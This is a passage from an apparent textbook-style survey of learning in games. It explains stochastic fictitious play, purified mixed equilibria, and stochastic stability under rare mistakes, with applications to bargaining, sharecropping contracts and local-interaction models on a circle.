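Fudenberg and Kreps found such a reason in an idea that Harsanyi published in 1973. Suppose that each player's payoffs vary a little from round to round, for reasons that only she can see. She then almost always strictly prefers one action, but her opponent, who can't see her reasons, finds her unpredictable. In the running game, suppose that the payoff from A is subject to a random shock, with every value between −1/2 and +1/2 equally likely. A player who believes that the other will play A with probability q expects A to earn 5q − 2 more than B before the shock. If q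 is between 0.3 and 0.5, her choice depends on the shock, and she plays A with probability 5q − 1.5. Below 0.3 she always plays B, and above 0.5 she always plays A.

An equilibrium of the disturbed game is a probability of playing A such that, if each player expects it of the other, each plays A with that probability. This game has three. Always playing A and always playing B both remain equilibria, because a shock of at most 1/2 can't outweigh a loss of 2 or 3. The mixed equilibrium moves from 2/5 to 3/8, since 5 × 3/8 − 1.5 = 3/8. With smaller shocks it would move less. A player who expects the other to play A with probability 3/8 also plays A three times in eight, without deliberately randomizing.

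### Why beliefs converge when the only equilibrium is mixed

Payoff shocks make mixing reasonable, but that alone doesn't show that players will learn to mix in the right proportions. Proposition 8.1 shows that they will in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium has both players randomising. If the players use fictitious play and the distribution of their payoff shocks meets a mild condition, they converge with probability one to the disturbed version of that equilibrium, whatever their starting weights.

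Matching pennies is such a game. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of heads in the two players' records after t rounds, and leave aside the starting weights, which make no difference in the end. If player 1 shows heads in the next round, a₁ rises by (1−a₁)/(t+1), and if she shows tails, it falls by a₁/(t+1). Her probability of showing heads depends on what she has seen player 2 do, so we can write it as β₁(a₂). The expected change in a₁ is then

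(β₁(a₂) − a₁)/(t+1),

and the same formula with the players exchanged holds for a₂. Each record drifts towards that player's current behaviour, in steps that shrink roughly like 1/t.

The rate of shrinking matters. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the drift can carry the records any distance, however late it is. The sum of the squares of these numbers is finite, which limits the total effect of chance. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, give this as the reason why the noise eventually becomes negligible. In the long run the records follow their expected motion, and we can study that as a pair of differential equations:

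da₁/dτ = β₁(a₂) − a₁ and da₂/dτ = β₂(a₁) − a₂,

where each unit of the time τ contains more and more rounds.

In matching pennies this motion circles the equilibrium. If player 2 has shown too many heads, player 1, who wants to match, shows more heads. Player 2, who wants to differ, then turns to tails, and player 1 follows. To prove that the motion spirals inwards, Fudenberg and Kreps compared it with a simpler one, in which the subtracted terms a₁ and a₂ stay fixed at their equilibrium values. The simpler motion follows closed loops around the equilibrium. At every point except the equilibrium, the true motion goes inside the loop through that point.

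Fudenberg and Kreps defined a function L that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and constant along each loop. Away from the equilibrium, the expected motion always reduces L, which makes it a Lyapunov function. In a symmetric version of matching pennies with evenly spread shocks, the loops near the equilibrium are circles, and the expected motion halves the distance to the centre each time the number of rounds doubles.

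Chance can still raise L in any particular round, but the expected change in L in round t is a negative term of order 1/t plus an error of at most order 1/t². The errors have a finite sum, and once we allow for them, L falls on average. Since L also cannot go below zero, it converges by a standard theorem. Its limit can't be above zero, because the negative terms would then add up to an infinite fall. So L goes to zero, both players' beliefs converge to the equilibrium, and their behaviour converges too.

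The result doesn't apply to coordination games, since they have at least two strict equilibria. Fudenberg and Kreps called their results limited and claimed only that players would plausibly learn a mixed equilibrium in some cases.

### Shocks in a coordination game

In 1995, Yuri Kaniovski and Peyton Young studied coordination games in which players see only samples of past play and sometimes make errors, but give the whole past equal weight. They proved that play in a two-by-two coordination game converges with probability one to a coordination equilibrium rather than the mixed one, as Foster and Young (1996) report in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*.

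In the running game with its shocks, learning moves players away from the mixed equilibrium. If both players believe that the other will play A with probability 0.40, each plays A half the time. This raises both beliefs, and the players end up at A. If both beliefs are 0.35, each plays A a quarter of the time, both beliefs fall, and the players end up at B.

If one belief is 0.40 and the other 0.35, the beliefs at first move towards each other. The player with the higher belief plays A more often, which raises the other's belief, and the player with the lower belief plays A less often, which lowers the other's. The pair in the battle of the sexes approaches its mixed equilibrium in this way, from opposite sides. But the average belief also drifts, upwards if it is above 3/8 and downwards if it is below. Only a pair whose average is exactly 3/8 would reach the mixed equilibrium, and random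 shocks keep moving the average away from that value. The pair in the battle of the sexes stays balanced because it faces no shocks.

Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, turned this into general theorems that don't require the shocks to be small. In two-by-two games with finitely many equilibria, the players' frequencies converge to one of these equilibria with probability one. The proof uses the fact that the expected motion shrinks areas. If the motion followed a closed loop on a plot of one player's frequency against the other's, it would carry the region inside the loop exactly onto itself, and the region's area couldn't shrink. Endless cycles are therefore impossible, and the frequencies have to settle.

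Benaïm and Hirsch also deal with the correlation that troubled Fudenberg and Kreps. If the two players' shocks are independent and the frequencies of their moves converge, then in the long run each combination of moves occurs as often as the separate frequencies imply. Two people who stayed at the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes would therefore meet in about four rounds out of nine, rather than never meeting. But they would not stay there, because play has zero probability of converging to an equilibrium if the expected motion leads away from it and every combination of moves is possible at that point.

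If the shocks are occasionally large enough to make any choice the best one, play converges to each stable equilibrium with positive probability, even if another equilibrium would be better for everyone. So in the running game, fictitious play with such shocks rules out the mixed equilibrium but can lead to either A or B. The players will also go on making every combination of moves, including mismatches, infinitely often. Deviations from an equilibrium become less and less likely to move the players away from it, because each new round counts for less in a growing record.

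Starting beliefs therefore still matter, as does how strongly players hold them. Fudenberg and Takahashi simulated a population playing a coordination game in which coordinating on A or on B gives the same payoff. When most players initially expected A, the population very probably settled on A. But when the minority who expected B gave their starting beliefs much more weight, the population very probably settled on B. The effect was stronger when players saw only their own matches than when they saw everyone's.

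The same paper partly connects the case of a fixed pair with that of a population of strangers. Players who learn only from their own encounters begin with different beliefs, so a theorem about two players need not apply to them. Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that these players' beliefs eventually become the same if the population is large enough relative to how sharply behaviour responds to beliefs. In the long run, the population then behaves as if it had one representative player in each role.

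It is harder to say which mixed equilibria people could learn when each player has more than two choices. *Learning purified mixed equilibria* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) studies games with three choices per player and finds that the answer often depends on how the payoff shocks are distributed. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibria that use all three choices are generically stable. Matching pennies fits this pattern. In symmetric games, such equilibria are generically unstable if the shocks meet a condition called balanced perturbation, and the running game fits that pattern.

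Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, proved convergence for four classes of games with any number of choices. The running game belongs to two of them. It is supermodular, which here means that a player has more reason to play A the more likely the other is to play it. It is also a potential game, which means that the change in a single number matches what any player gains or loses by switching alone. We can set this number to 3 when both play A, 2 when both play B and 0 when they mismatch, since a player who alone leaves A loses 3 and one who alone leaves B loses 2. The main obstacle to the proof was that random shocks make the expected motion hard to analyse when there are many choices. They showed that the shocks affect behaviour exactly as a non-random penalty would, where the penalty depends on how a player mixes and becomes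 very steep as she approaches certainty. This removed the shocks from the equations and let them find Lyapunov functions for three of the classes. They used a different method for supermodular games.

### Coordination games that players never learn

A coordination game with many choices may not belong to any of these classes. Foster and Young found two such games in which ordinary fictitious play, without shocks, never approaches an equilibrium.

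In their doctrines game, two groups of academics repeatedly announce a position. There are three doctrines, each in two versions, and both groups want to announce the same version of the same doctrine. A fourth pair of choices only starts the process. The groups soon agree on doctrine A but announce different versions of it. Each then switches to the version the other has just announced, so they disagree again. Consider the total that one of the groups would have earned by always announcing the same position against all the other group's past announcements. Every two rounds of disagreement add 30 points to this total for either version of A and 36 points for either version of B. Eventually both groups move to doctrine B, again in different versions, then to C, and then back to A.

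The first three squabbles last 2, 14 and 74 rounds. After that, the length of each squabble is six times that of the previous one minus five times that of the one before that, which gives 374 rounds and then 1,874. Because each squabble is about five times as long as the last, the latest always outweighs all the earlier ones in the record, and the frequencies never settle. Neither beliefs nor behaviour converges here, whereas in the battle of the sexes the beliefs did.

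Foster and Young admit that this example is delicate, since a slight change in the payoffs would spoil it, and if the players agreed once by accident they would go on agreeing. They designed their other example to be more robust. In it, Rick and Cathy are in love but may not talk to each other. Once a day each of them chooses one of seven pairs of horses on a merry-go-round. Sitting side by side gives each of them 6. If they sit on opposite sides they can still see each other quite well, but one has to crane further and gets 4, while the other gets 5. From suitable starting choices, fictitious play keeps them on opposite sides for ever. One moves a place clockwise, later the other does too, and they continue like this round the circle. In one run that Foster and Young report, the first four stages of this chase last 8, 14, 23 and 54 rounds, and the twentieth lasts 99,719.

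The merry-go-round shows how players in a coordination game can get stuck when they have a fairly good alternative to matching. Rick and Cathy each act sensibly in every round, because the opposite side is the best reply to where the other has mostly sat.

Foster and Young argue that fictitious play fails because it has too little randomness to escape an unproductive pattern and gives too much weight to the distant past. Forgetting alone doesn't help, as the example of the players with three-round memories shows. Young had proved in 1993 that combining forgetting with randomness works. In his model, each player plays a best response to a random sample from a limited number of recent rounds. If the samples contain at most half of the rounds that the players remember, the players reach a coordination equilibrium with probability one. Differences between the samples eventually break any cycle,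 and once the players have matched in the same way for as long as they can remember, continuing is the best response to every sample. Foster and Young conjecture that a rule needs both forgetting and randomness to guarantee coordination in every game of this kind. They expect Kaniovski and Young's model, which has randomness but no forgetting, to fail in the merry-go-round game, though they do not try to prove it.

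### Randomising on purpose

In all these models the randomness comes from outside the players' reasoning. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller considered players who randomise deliberately. These players care about the whole series of payoffs and understand the situation they share, but they have no common names for the choices, so at the start nothing singles out one way of matching. They randomise until they happen to match, then use that match as a precedent.

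With two choices that have equal payoffs, such players have an even chance of matching in each round. They need two rounds on average to match, and the chance that they fail ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. With three choices, a failure to match can help them, because it leaves exactly one choice that neither has used, and both can see which it is.

Fictitious players also stay together after a single match, so the two kinds of players differ in what they do before it. After a miss, a fictitious player only adds one to a tally. Crawford and Haller's players know that the other person is trying to solve the same problem. They see that if both respond to a miss in the same predictable way, they will miss again, so they choose at random until they match.

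This takes far less time than fictitious play can, but it requires much more of the players. Each has to understand the problem, believe that the other understands it too, and expect the other to treat the first match as a precedent. In the running game, players who reason like this might also see that matching on B gives each of them 4 rather than 3, and both choose B at once. That brings back the question of why either should trust the other to choose B.

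## How do rare mistakes turn many stable equilibria into one prediction?

When a population follows a best-response rule without error, the game in our running example has two stable equilibria, all-A and all-B, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. If players keep making occasional mistakes, neither convention lasts forever, because eventually enough people will err at once to overturn it. But one convention may be much harder to overturn than the other, and the population will then spend most of its time in that one.

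Foster and Young (1990) brought this idea into game theory in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. They used it to criticize evolutionary stability, which considers only one small group of newcomers at a time. If random shocks never stop, a second group can arrive before the first has gone, and several groups together may succeed even if each would have failed alone.

Foster and Young applied the shocks to the population as a whole. In the 1993 models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Peyton Young, each individual player departs from her rule by mistake with probability ε. Blume's *Population Games* (1995) contrasts these mistakes with the trembles of the older refinements, which exist only in the players' beliefs. A strict equilibrium survives any slight doubt about the opponent, but real mistakes can accumulate until the doubt is no longer slight.

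### Making the mistakes rare

When ε is above zero, the population can move from any state to any other in a single period, because the mistakes needed for that move always have some chance of happening together. No state is therefore absorbing. Over time, the share of periods the population spends in each state approaches a fixed number that doesn't depend on where it started. These shares make up the invariant distribution.

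As ε shrinks towards zero, the shares approach a limit. In this limit, every state that the population would leave for good without mistakes has a share of zero, so in the running game only all-A and all-B can have positive shares. A state is stochastically stable if its share in the limit is positive.

The result depends on the order of these steps. If we set ε to zero first and then wait, history determines the outcome, as before, but it has no effect if we wait first and then reduce ε. The prediction therefore applies to a population that rarely makes mistakes but has had time to make a great many, which can take extremely long.

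### Forty mistakes against sixty

Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed uniform matching in a finite population. Suppose there are 101 players, so each has 100 possible opponents. A player who reconsiders prefers A if more than 40 of the others play it, prefers B if fewer than 40 do, and picks at random if exactly 40 do.

Suppose everyone plays B, and 40 players switch to A by mistake in the same period. Each remaining B-player now sees 40 A-players and is indifferent between A and B. If one of them reconsiders next and happens to choose A, the remaining B-players see 41 A-players and strictly prefer A, so the whole population can switch to A without another mistake. If only 39 players switch by mistake, everyone who reconsiders chooses B, and the population returns to everyone playing B.

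In the other direction, 40 mistakes are not enough. Each remaining A-player still sees 60 other A-players and only 40 B-players, so A is clearly better. It takes 60 mistakes to reduce the number of other A-players she sees to 40.

The chance of 40 simultaneous mistakes is of order ε⁴⁰ and the chance of 60 is of order ε⁶⁰. The ratio of the second to the first goes to zero as ε does. All-A is therefore stochastically stable and all-B is not, although B gives everyone a higher payoff.

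The comparison becomes exact if players reconsider one at a time, as in Blume's version of the model. Suppose a player who reconsiders makes the worse choice with probability ε, and compare the state with n A-players to the state with one more. The two differ only in one player's choice, and in both she sees n A-players among the other 100. If n is below 40, A is the worse choice, so the odds that she moves the population up rather than down are ε to 1−ε. If n is above 40, the odds are reversed, and at 40 they are even.

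In the long run the population must move up between two neighbouring states as often as it moves down, which links the time it spends in one to the time it spends in the other. Multiplying these links together from 0 to 101 gives 40 factors of ε/(1−ε) and 60 factors of (1−ε)/ε. The number of players who could make each move also matters, but these numbers cancel over the whole range. The result is

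time at all-A ÷ time at all-B = ((1−ε)/ε)²⁰,

where 20 is the difference between the two counts. If players err one time in ten, the ratio is about 12 billion billion. Even if they err four times in ten, it is about 3,300. With so many mistakes the population is hardly ever exactly at a convention, but at one mistake in ten the ratio is nearly the same for time spent near A and time spent near B.

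The payoff of 4 at B affects the counts only through the threshold. If two B-players earned 5 each instead of 4, the threshold would be one half and neither convention would have an advantage. Mistakes would favour B only if its payoff were above 5, with A's still at 3.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob used a slightly different rule. Their players compare what A-players and B-players currently earn on average and move towards the choice that is doing better. With 101 players, this changes the counts to 41 and 61. Weidenholzer cites Sandholm's observation that this rule is a form of imitation, because a player who uses it ignores how her own switch changes the distribution of play. Kandori, Mailath and Rob needed to assume very little about the speed of adjustment, as long as the choice that earns more gains users.

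### Counting trees

When there are three or more conventions, comparing them two at a time isn't enough, because the route from one to another that takes the fewest mistakes may pass through a third. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had already developed a method for systems with small random disturbances. Kandori, Mailath and Rob adapted it, as did Young.

We first find the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population from each convention to each of the others. We then draw trees, each with one convention as its root and one arrow out of every other convention, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The stochastically stable conventions are the roots of the trees with the fewest total mistakes along their arrows.

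The method works because a state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities along its arrows. A tree that requires r mistakes contributes a term of order ε to the power r. As ε shrinks, the trees that require the fewest mistakes outweigh all the others. In the running game, each convention has only one tree. The tree rooted at all-A requires 40 mistakes, and the tree rooted at all-B requires 60.

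Young's *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) illustrates the method with three conventions about property in marriage. A man and a woman each propose an arrangement, and they get nothing unless they propose the same one. If the woman owns everything, she gets 5 and he gets 1. If the man does, the payoffs are reversed. Joint ownership gives them 3 each. The table shows the share of one sex that must make mistakes to move the population from one convention to another.

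| From | To women own | To joint | To men own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women own** | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| **Joint** | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| **Men own** | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

For example, when women own everything, a man who believes that a share p of women will propose male ownership expects a payoff of 5p from proposing it himself and 1−p from following custom, so he switches once p reaches 1/6.

Each convention is the root of three trees. The tree with the least resistance rooted at joint ownership goes from one form of sole ownership to the other, with a resistance of 1/6, and from there to joint ownership, with a resistance of 1/4, for a total of 5/12. The lowest total for a tree rooted at either form of sole ownership is 3/8 + 1/6, or 13/24, so joint ownership is stochastically stable. Young notes that it would still be stable if managing property together were costly and brought each partner less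 than 3. Anything above √5, or about 2.24, is enough, even though the couple's total could then be well below the 6 they get under sole ownership.

Young interprets this to mean that extreme arrangements leave one group dissatisfied, and that a dissatisfied group needs little encouragement to try something else. But the encouragement in the calculation is odd, because ending female ownership requires one sixth of the women to mistakenly propose giving up all their property, which the men then accept. This can happen only if people are as likely to make mistakes against their own interests as in favour of them.

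When players have more than two choices, stochastic stability and risk dominance can also select different equilibria. In Young's example, the risk-dominant equilibrium gives the two sides payoffs of 4 and 10, but the stochastically stable equilibrium gives each side 6.

### Learning from a sample of recent play

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's players respond to what the whole population is doing. Young added mistakes to his sampling model, in which players know much less. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015) describes a version with two populations, one for each role in the game. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each population plays. Each player responds to a random sample of what the other population did in the last m rounds, but with probability ε chooses at random instead.

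Players in fictitious play use the whole record, so the longer a convention lasts, the harder it is to overturn. Young's players forget whatever happened more than m rounds ago, so the number of mistakes needed to overturn a convention never grows. Because a state is a list of the last m rounds, forgetting also keeps the number of possible states finite, which allows us to use the method of trees.

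Suppose each player samples ten past plays and the population has settled on B. If four players in one role play A by mistake, a player in the other role may sample all four. She is then indifferent between A and B and may play A. If enough players in her role do the same before the four mistakes are forgotten, players in the first role will start to see A in their own samples, and the population can switch to A without further mistakes. Switching from A to B takes six mistakes.

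The counts of four and six depend on the size of the sample, not the population. If everyone knows ten precedents, tipping a country of a million people takes as many mistakes as tipping a village. Players in Young's model know different things from players in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's, but in both models the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable for games with two choices.

When ε is small but positive, a population in either model keeps the same convention for a long time and then switches quite suddenly. Young calls this punctuated equilibrium, borrowing a term from biology. Two communities without contact can therefore follow different conventions at the same time, even if they are alike in every other way. This means that a single community following a convention other than the predicted one is weak evidence against the theory.

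### Keyboards

The inventors of these models hoped to explain real institutions. Young (1996) suggests in *The Economics of Convention* that almost all economic and social institutions depend on conventions to some extent. His examples include which side of the road Europeans drive on and the terms on which farmers share crops.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob mentioned the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became the standard largely by accident and survived because so many people had learned it, although the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Other economists have disputed whether Dvorak was faster.

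The model's prediction for such a case depends on what players get when they mismatch. In the running game, A has the advantage because an A-player gets 2 when she meets a B-player. Suppose instead that both players get nothing from a mismatch, as might be roughly true of a typist who sits down at the wrong keyboard. The threshold then rises from 2/5 to 4/7. With 101 players, moving from all-B to all-A now takes 58 mistakes and moving back takes only 43, so the model predicts B, the convention with the higher payoff. The same is true of any two-choice game of this kind in which both players get the same payoff from a mismatch.

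So anyone who accepts the model and thinks QWERTY is inferior has to believe either that mismatches are worse for Dvorak typists or that not enough time has passed. The model also assumes that a typist can change layouts without effort or expense whenever she reconsiders. Learning a new layout takes weeks, and it seems odd to assume that someone who learns one other than the prevailing standard did so by mistake.

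### Dividing a pie

In another 1993 paper, Young applied the approach to bargaining. Members of two classes, say landlords and tenants, meet in pairs, and each demands a share of a fixed pie. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Every division of the whole pie is a strict equilibrium, because a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less gets a smaller share.

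Suppose the pie has ten pieces, people must demand whole pieces, and by custom landlords get eight and tenants two. Some tenants mistakenly demand three. A landlord who expects a share p of tenants to do this gets 8(1−p) on average if he insists on eight, and seven for certain if he gives way, so he gives way once p reaches 1/8. To move the custom back from seven and three, tenants would have to expect 1/3 of landlords to demand eight before they settled for two. People with a large portion lose proportionally little by giving up one piece, so they yield more easily. At five and five, either side gives way only when it expects at least 1/5 of the other side to demand six, and a smaller share is enough to upset any other division.

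If the two sides value the pie differently, the selected division is close to the one that maximises the product of their utilities, provided that people can demand fine enough shares and both sides are equally well informed. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash derived in 1950 from axioms about reasonable settlements. Suppose landlords care only about the expected amount, while a tenant's utility is the square root of what she gets, which makes her averse to risk. The product is then largest when she gets a third of the pie, instead of the half she would get if she also cared only about the expected amount.

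One mistaken demand makes up half of a sample of two but only a tenth of a sample of ten, so people with small samples are more easily led to concede. Young concludes that a class does worse the less its least informed members know. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some players predict the other side's best response and reply to that instead. The Nash solution is still the prediction if everyone is equally informed.

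Young also describes an experiment that Edoardo Gallo reported in 2014. Groups of six human buyers repeatedly bargained over 17 units with a computerised seller, which followed Young's rule but made random demands 5 per cent of the time. Each buyer saw a sample of the seller's recent demands to the buyers linked to her. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five buyers made the same demand for four rounds in a row, after 33 rounds on average. As predicted, buyers demanded about 10 per cent more when all six saw samples of eight demands than when five of them saw samples of only two.

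This supports the claim about information better than the claim about selection. The buyers' customary demand ranged from 9 to 14 units, so play had not settled on one division after 50 rounds. Since the seller was a program, only the buyers could have behaved differently from the theory.

### Contracts and the rules of the game

Young's example about marriage belongs to a more general theory about which rules of interaction last. Each class has its own preferences over the possible sets of rules, and people can deal with each other only if they agree on the rules. Young measures a class's satisfaction as a fraction of the most it could get under any of the available rules. He proves that rare mistakes select efficient rules, meaning that no alternative is better for every class. These rules also come close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied class. For example, joint ownership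 gives each sex three fifths of its maximum, whereas sole ownership gives one of them only a fifth. In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) similarly finds that contracts tend to be efficient and to give both sides payoffs near the middle of the possible range.

These conclusions are more optimistic than the result for the running game, where the population settles on the worse equilibrium. They differ because Young assumes that people who propose different rules get nothing, so no proposal protects against a mismatch the way A does in the running game. Young also assumes that each set of rules leads to only one outcome, that everyone correctly anticipates her payoff from it, and that any member of one class may meet any member of another.

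He relaxed the assumption that people make mistakes independently, since a speech or a news story can change many minds at once. If each such event affects the same small number of people, overturning any convention takes proportionally fewer events, and the ranking of the conventions stays the same. An event that reached a large part of the population could change the ranking.

The prediction also depends on a detail of the bargaining. Suppose the only change is that two people whose demands add up to less than the whole pie now get nothing. The two sides can propose any division, but they must propose exactly the same one to reach a deal. Mistakes then select the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead of the Nash solution, so each side gets the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. The cautious tenant would get about 38 per cent of the pie instead of 33. Young took this as a sign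 that the outcome is sensitive to how one models a single encounter, but he still conjectured that mistakes favour outcomes near the middle in a wide variety of models.

The most detailed field evidence comes from farming. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined 935 Illinois contracts from a 1995 survey. Under these contracts, a tenant farms someone else's land for a share of the crop. In the north of the state, about 95 per cent of tenants got half of the crop. In the south, where the soil is poorer on average, 54 per cent got two thirds and 31 per cent got three fifths. Yet within a single county, the best farms could be nearly twice as productive as the worst and still use the same share. Farms with equally good soil often used different shares in different regions.

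To explain this, Young and Burke proposed a model in which landlords want a high rent but also want to conform to the contracts on neighbouring farms, and tenants must earn at least what they could get elsewhere. Contracts come up for renewal one at a time, and a choice is less likely the further its payoff falls below that of the best choice. The most likely pattern is a patchwork of regions, each with a uniform share that roughly suits its average soil. The survey found this pattern, although the model assumes the appeal of simple fractions rather than explaining it.

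Young and Burke did not have the data to estimate how strongly farmers want to conform. A survey of one year also can't show how the customs arose, so it is better evidence that customs keep shares stable than that rare mistakes selected them. Another possible explanation is that the uniformity is only apparent, because better land attracts better tenants, who earn their extra income through better work. Burke tested this by comparing tenants' earnings on different land. Tenants on better land kept a sizeable part of the extra value the soil produced, even after she allowed for differences in the quality of their work.

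## How long does selection take, and why does it matter who meets whom?

When mistakes are rare, the running example has a single long-run prediction, all-A, but that prediction is of little use if play takes longer to reach all-A than the population lasts. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, asked how long it takes. Like Kandori, Mailath and Rob, he assumed myopic players who occasionally experiment, and he agreed that this leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium. He found that how fast they approach it depends on who meets whom.

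### Waiting for forty people to err

Suppose that 101 players all play B, and that each is equally likely to meet any of the others. As before, about 40 of them have to play A by mistake before the rest will follow. In general the number is (N−1)q*, rounded up, where N is the size of the population. Weidenholzer gives the expected wait for all-A as of order

ε^(−⌈(N−1)q*⌉),

where the half-brackets stand for rounding up. If players err one time in a hundred, this is 10⁸⁰ periods.

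That figure leaves out constant factors, which are large here because it doesn't matter which 40 players err. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 players out of 101, so the chance that exactly 40 of them err in the same period is about 1 in 10⁵². Mistakes last longer if players don't reconsider in every period. If each reconsiders half the time, the chance of finding 40 A-players at a given moment rises to roughly 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even then, at one period per second, the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ periods.

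More frequent mistakes shorten the wait, but even if players err one time in ten, the chance that 40 err at once is only about 4 in 10¹⁵. A larger population lengthens the wait because the number of simultaneous mistakes needed grows in proportion, reaching 400 with 1,001 players.

So under uniform matching, a population's behavior within any realistic period depends on where it started. If 30 of the 101 players start with A, the population moves to all-B and stays there, and if 50 do, it moves to all-A. Economists call this path dependence. Weidenholzer suggests treating a convention like all-B as stable in the medium run, which in this example is longer than any society has lasted.

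Kandori, Mailath and Rob had seen the difficulty themselves and used their keyboard example to point out that independent switches by individuals are very unlikely to dislodge QWERTY in any reasonable time.

Uniform matching describes some cases better than others. Weidenholzer thinks it suits merchants, who care about the bids and offers in the market and not about who makes them. It suits the choice of a text editor less well, because people care mostly about which editor their own colleagues use.

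### A circle of neighbours

Ellison put the players on a circle. Each player meets only the k nearest players on her left and the k nearest on her right, and is equally likely to meet any of them. She has to play the same action, A or B, with all of them.

In the version Weidenholzer sets out, each player reconsiders her choice in each period with a fixed probability below one, and otherwise repeats it. This is called inertia. A player who reconsiders plays a best response to what her neighbours did in the previous period, so the threshold of two fifths now applies only to her neighbours.

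With k = 1 each player has two neighbours, and one A-player among them is enough, because a half is more than two fifths. Suppose everyone plays B until one player switches to A by mistake. Here is the part of the circle around her, at three successive moments:

```
B B B B A B B B B
B B B A A A B B B
B B A A A A A B B
```

Both of her neighbours now have one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour, so they switch to A if they reconsider. The players next to them are then in the same position. A eventually spreads around the whole circle without anyone further out having to make a mistake.

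The first step depends on chance, since the player who made the mistake has two B-neighbours and will return to B if she reconsiders. But once two A-players stand next to each other, each keeps playing A because the other does. If players reconsider half the time, almost four in five single mistakes start a spread that only further mistakes could stop.

With k = 2 each player has four neighbours and needs two A-players among them. A single mistake now achieves nothing, because each neighbour sees only one A-player in four. Two adjacent mistakes can be enough:

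```
B B B B A A B B B B
B B B A A A A B B B
B B A A A A A A B B
```

The B-player next to the pair at either end has two A-players on one side and two B-players on the other, so she switches if she reconsiders. The first step is again the risky one, because each member of the pair has only one A-player among her neighbours and would go back to B if she reconsidered before anyone joined them. A group of three is safe because each member has the other two among her four neighbours. If players reconsider half the time, about two in five adjacent pairs reach that size.

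The same argument works for any k. If a B-player is next to a run of k A-players, half of her neighbours play A. A is the best response to an even split because it is risk-dominant, so the group grows at its edges. Once it has k + 1 members, each has at least k neighbours who play A and no reason to switch to B.

### Everyone gains by switching, and everyone ends up worse off

A can replace B, even though two A-players earn 3 each and two B-players earn 4 each, because a B-player at the edge does better by switching. Suppose k = 1 and she has one neighbour of each kind. If she keeps playing B, she earns 0 from the A-player and 4 from the B-player, an average of 2. If she switches to A, she earns 3 and 2, an average of 2.5.

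Her remaining B-neighbour had been earning 4 from everyone she met, and the switch cuts her average to 2. She can get 2.5 by switching to A herself, which lowers the next player's average in the same way. Once A has spread all the way round, everyone earns 3, a quarter less than before, even though each player who switched because of her neighbours raised her own payoff at the time.

Faster selection therefore doesn't help the players in the running game. A population that starts at B, the better convention, keeps it more or less forever under uniform matching because overturning it takes so long, but soon loses it on the circle.

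### Why a few B-players do not spread

Now suppose everyone plays A, and three neighbouring players switch to B by mistake. With k = 1:

```
A A A B B B A A A
A A A A B A A A A
A A A A A A A A A
```

The A-players beside the group and the B-players at its edges each have one A-neighbour, so the A-players stay with A and the B-players switch back when they reconsider. The group shrinks from both ends, and a longer group would shrink in the same way, only more slowly. Without new mistakes, a border between long stretches of A-players and B-players moves only in A's favour. Different conventions therefore can't persist side by side on this circle, although they did among the Illinois farmers, whose soils differed between regions.

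For B to take over, mistakes have to break up every group of k + 1 adjacent A-players. If one such group remains, none of its members will switch to B, and A will spread from it back to the rest of the circle. So every stretch of k + 1 players must contain at least one mistake. On a circle of 101 players, that means at least 50 mistakes when k = 1 and at least 33 when k = 2.

Weidenholzer compares the number of mistakes needed to start the spread of A, which is at most k, with the number needed to undo it, which is at least N/(k+1), rounded down. When N exceeds (k+1)², the second number is larger, so all-A is the only stochastically stable state. With 101 players, this condition holds for every k up to 9.

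The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At k = 10 it fails, since 11² is 121. But in the running game an edge player with twenty neighbours needs only eight A-players among them to choose A, so eight mistakes can start the spread, while undoing it still takes at least nine, and A remains the selected convention. If k reached 50, each of the 101 players would meet all the others, which is uniform matching, where A is also selected.

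### Comparing the waits

The circle and uniform matching select the same convention in the running game, but at very different speeds. On the circle, the expected wait until everyone plays A is at most of order ε^(−k), where k does not depend on N. The table compares the expected waits under the two matching rules for an error rate of one in a hundred, again omitting constant factors.

| Players | Who meets whom | Mistakes that can lead from all-B to all-A | Mistakes needed to overturn all-A | Order of the wait for all-A |
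|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Everyone | 40 | 60 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 101 | Circle, k = 1 | 1 | at least 50 | 10² |
| 101 | Circle, k = 2 | 2 | at least 33 | 10⁴ |
| 1,001 | Everyone | 400 | 600 | 10⁸⁰⁰ |
| 1,001 | Circle, k = 1 | 1 | at least 500 | 10² |
| 1,001 | Circle, k = 2 | 2 | at least 333 | 10⁴ |

As under uniform matching, the constants shorten the wait. With 101 players and k = 1, someone makes a mistake in nearly two periods out of three, so a lasting group of A-players forms almost at once. If players reconsider half the time, each edge of the group advances by one player every two periods on average, and a single group would cover the circle in about a hundred periods. In practice the process takes less time, because mistakes elsewhere start other groups.

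With k = 2, two particular neighbours err in the same period once in 10,000 periods. But the circle has 101 adjacent pairs, so some pair errs together about once every hundred periods. Some of these pairs die out and the rest take time to spread, so the population should reach A within a few hundred periods.

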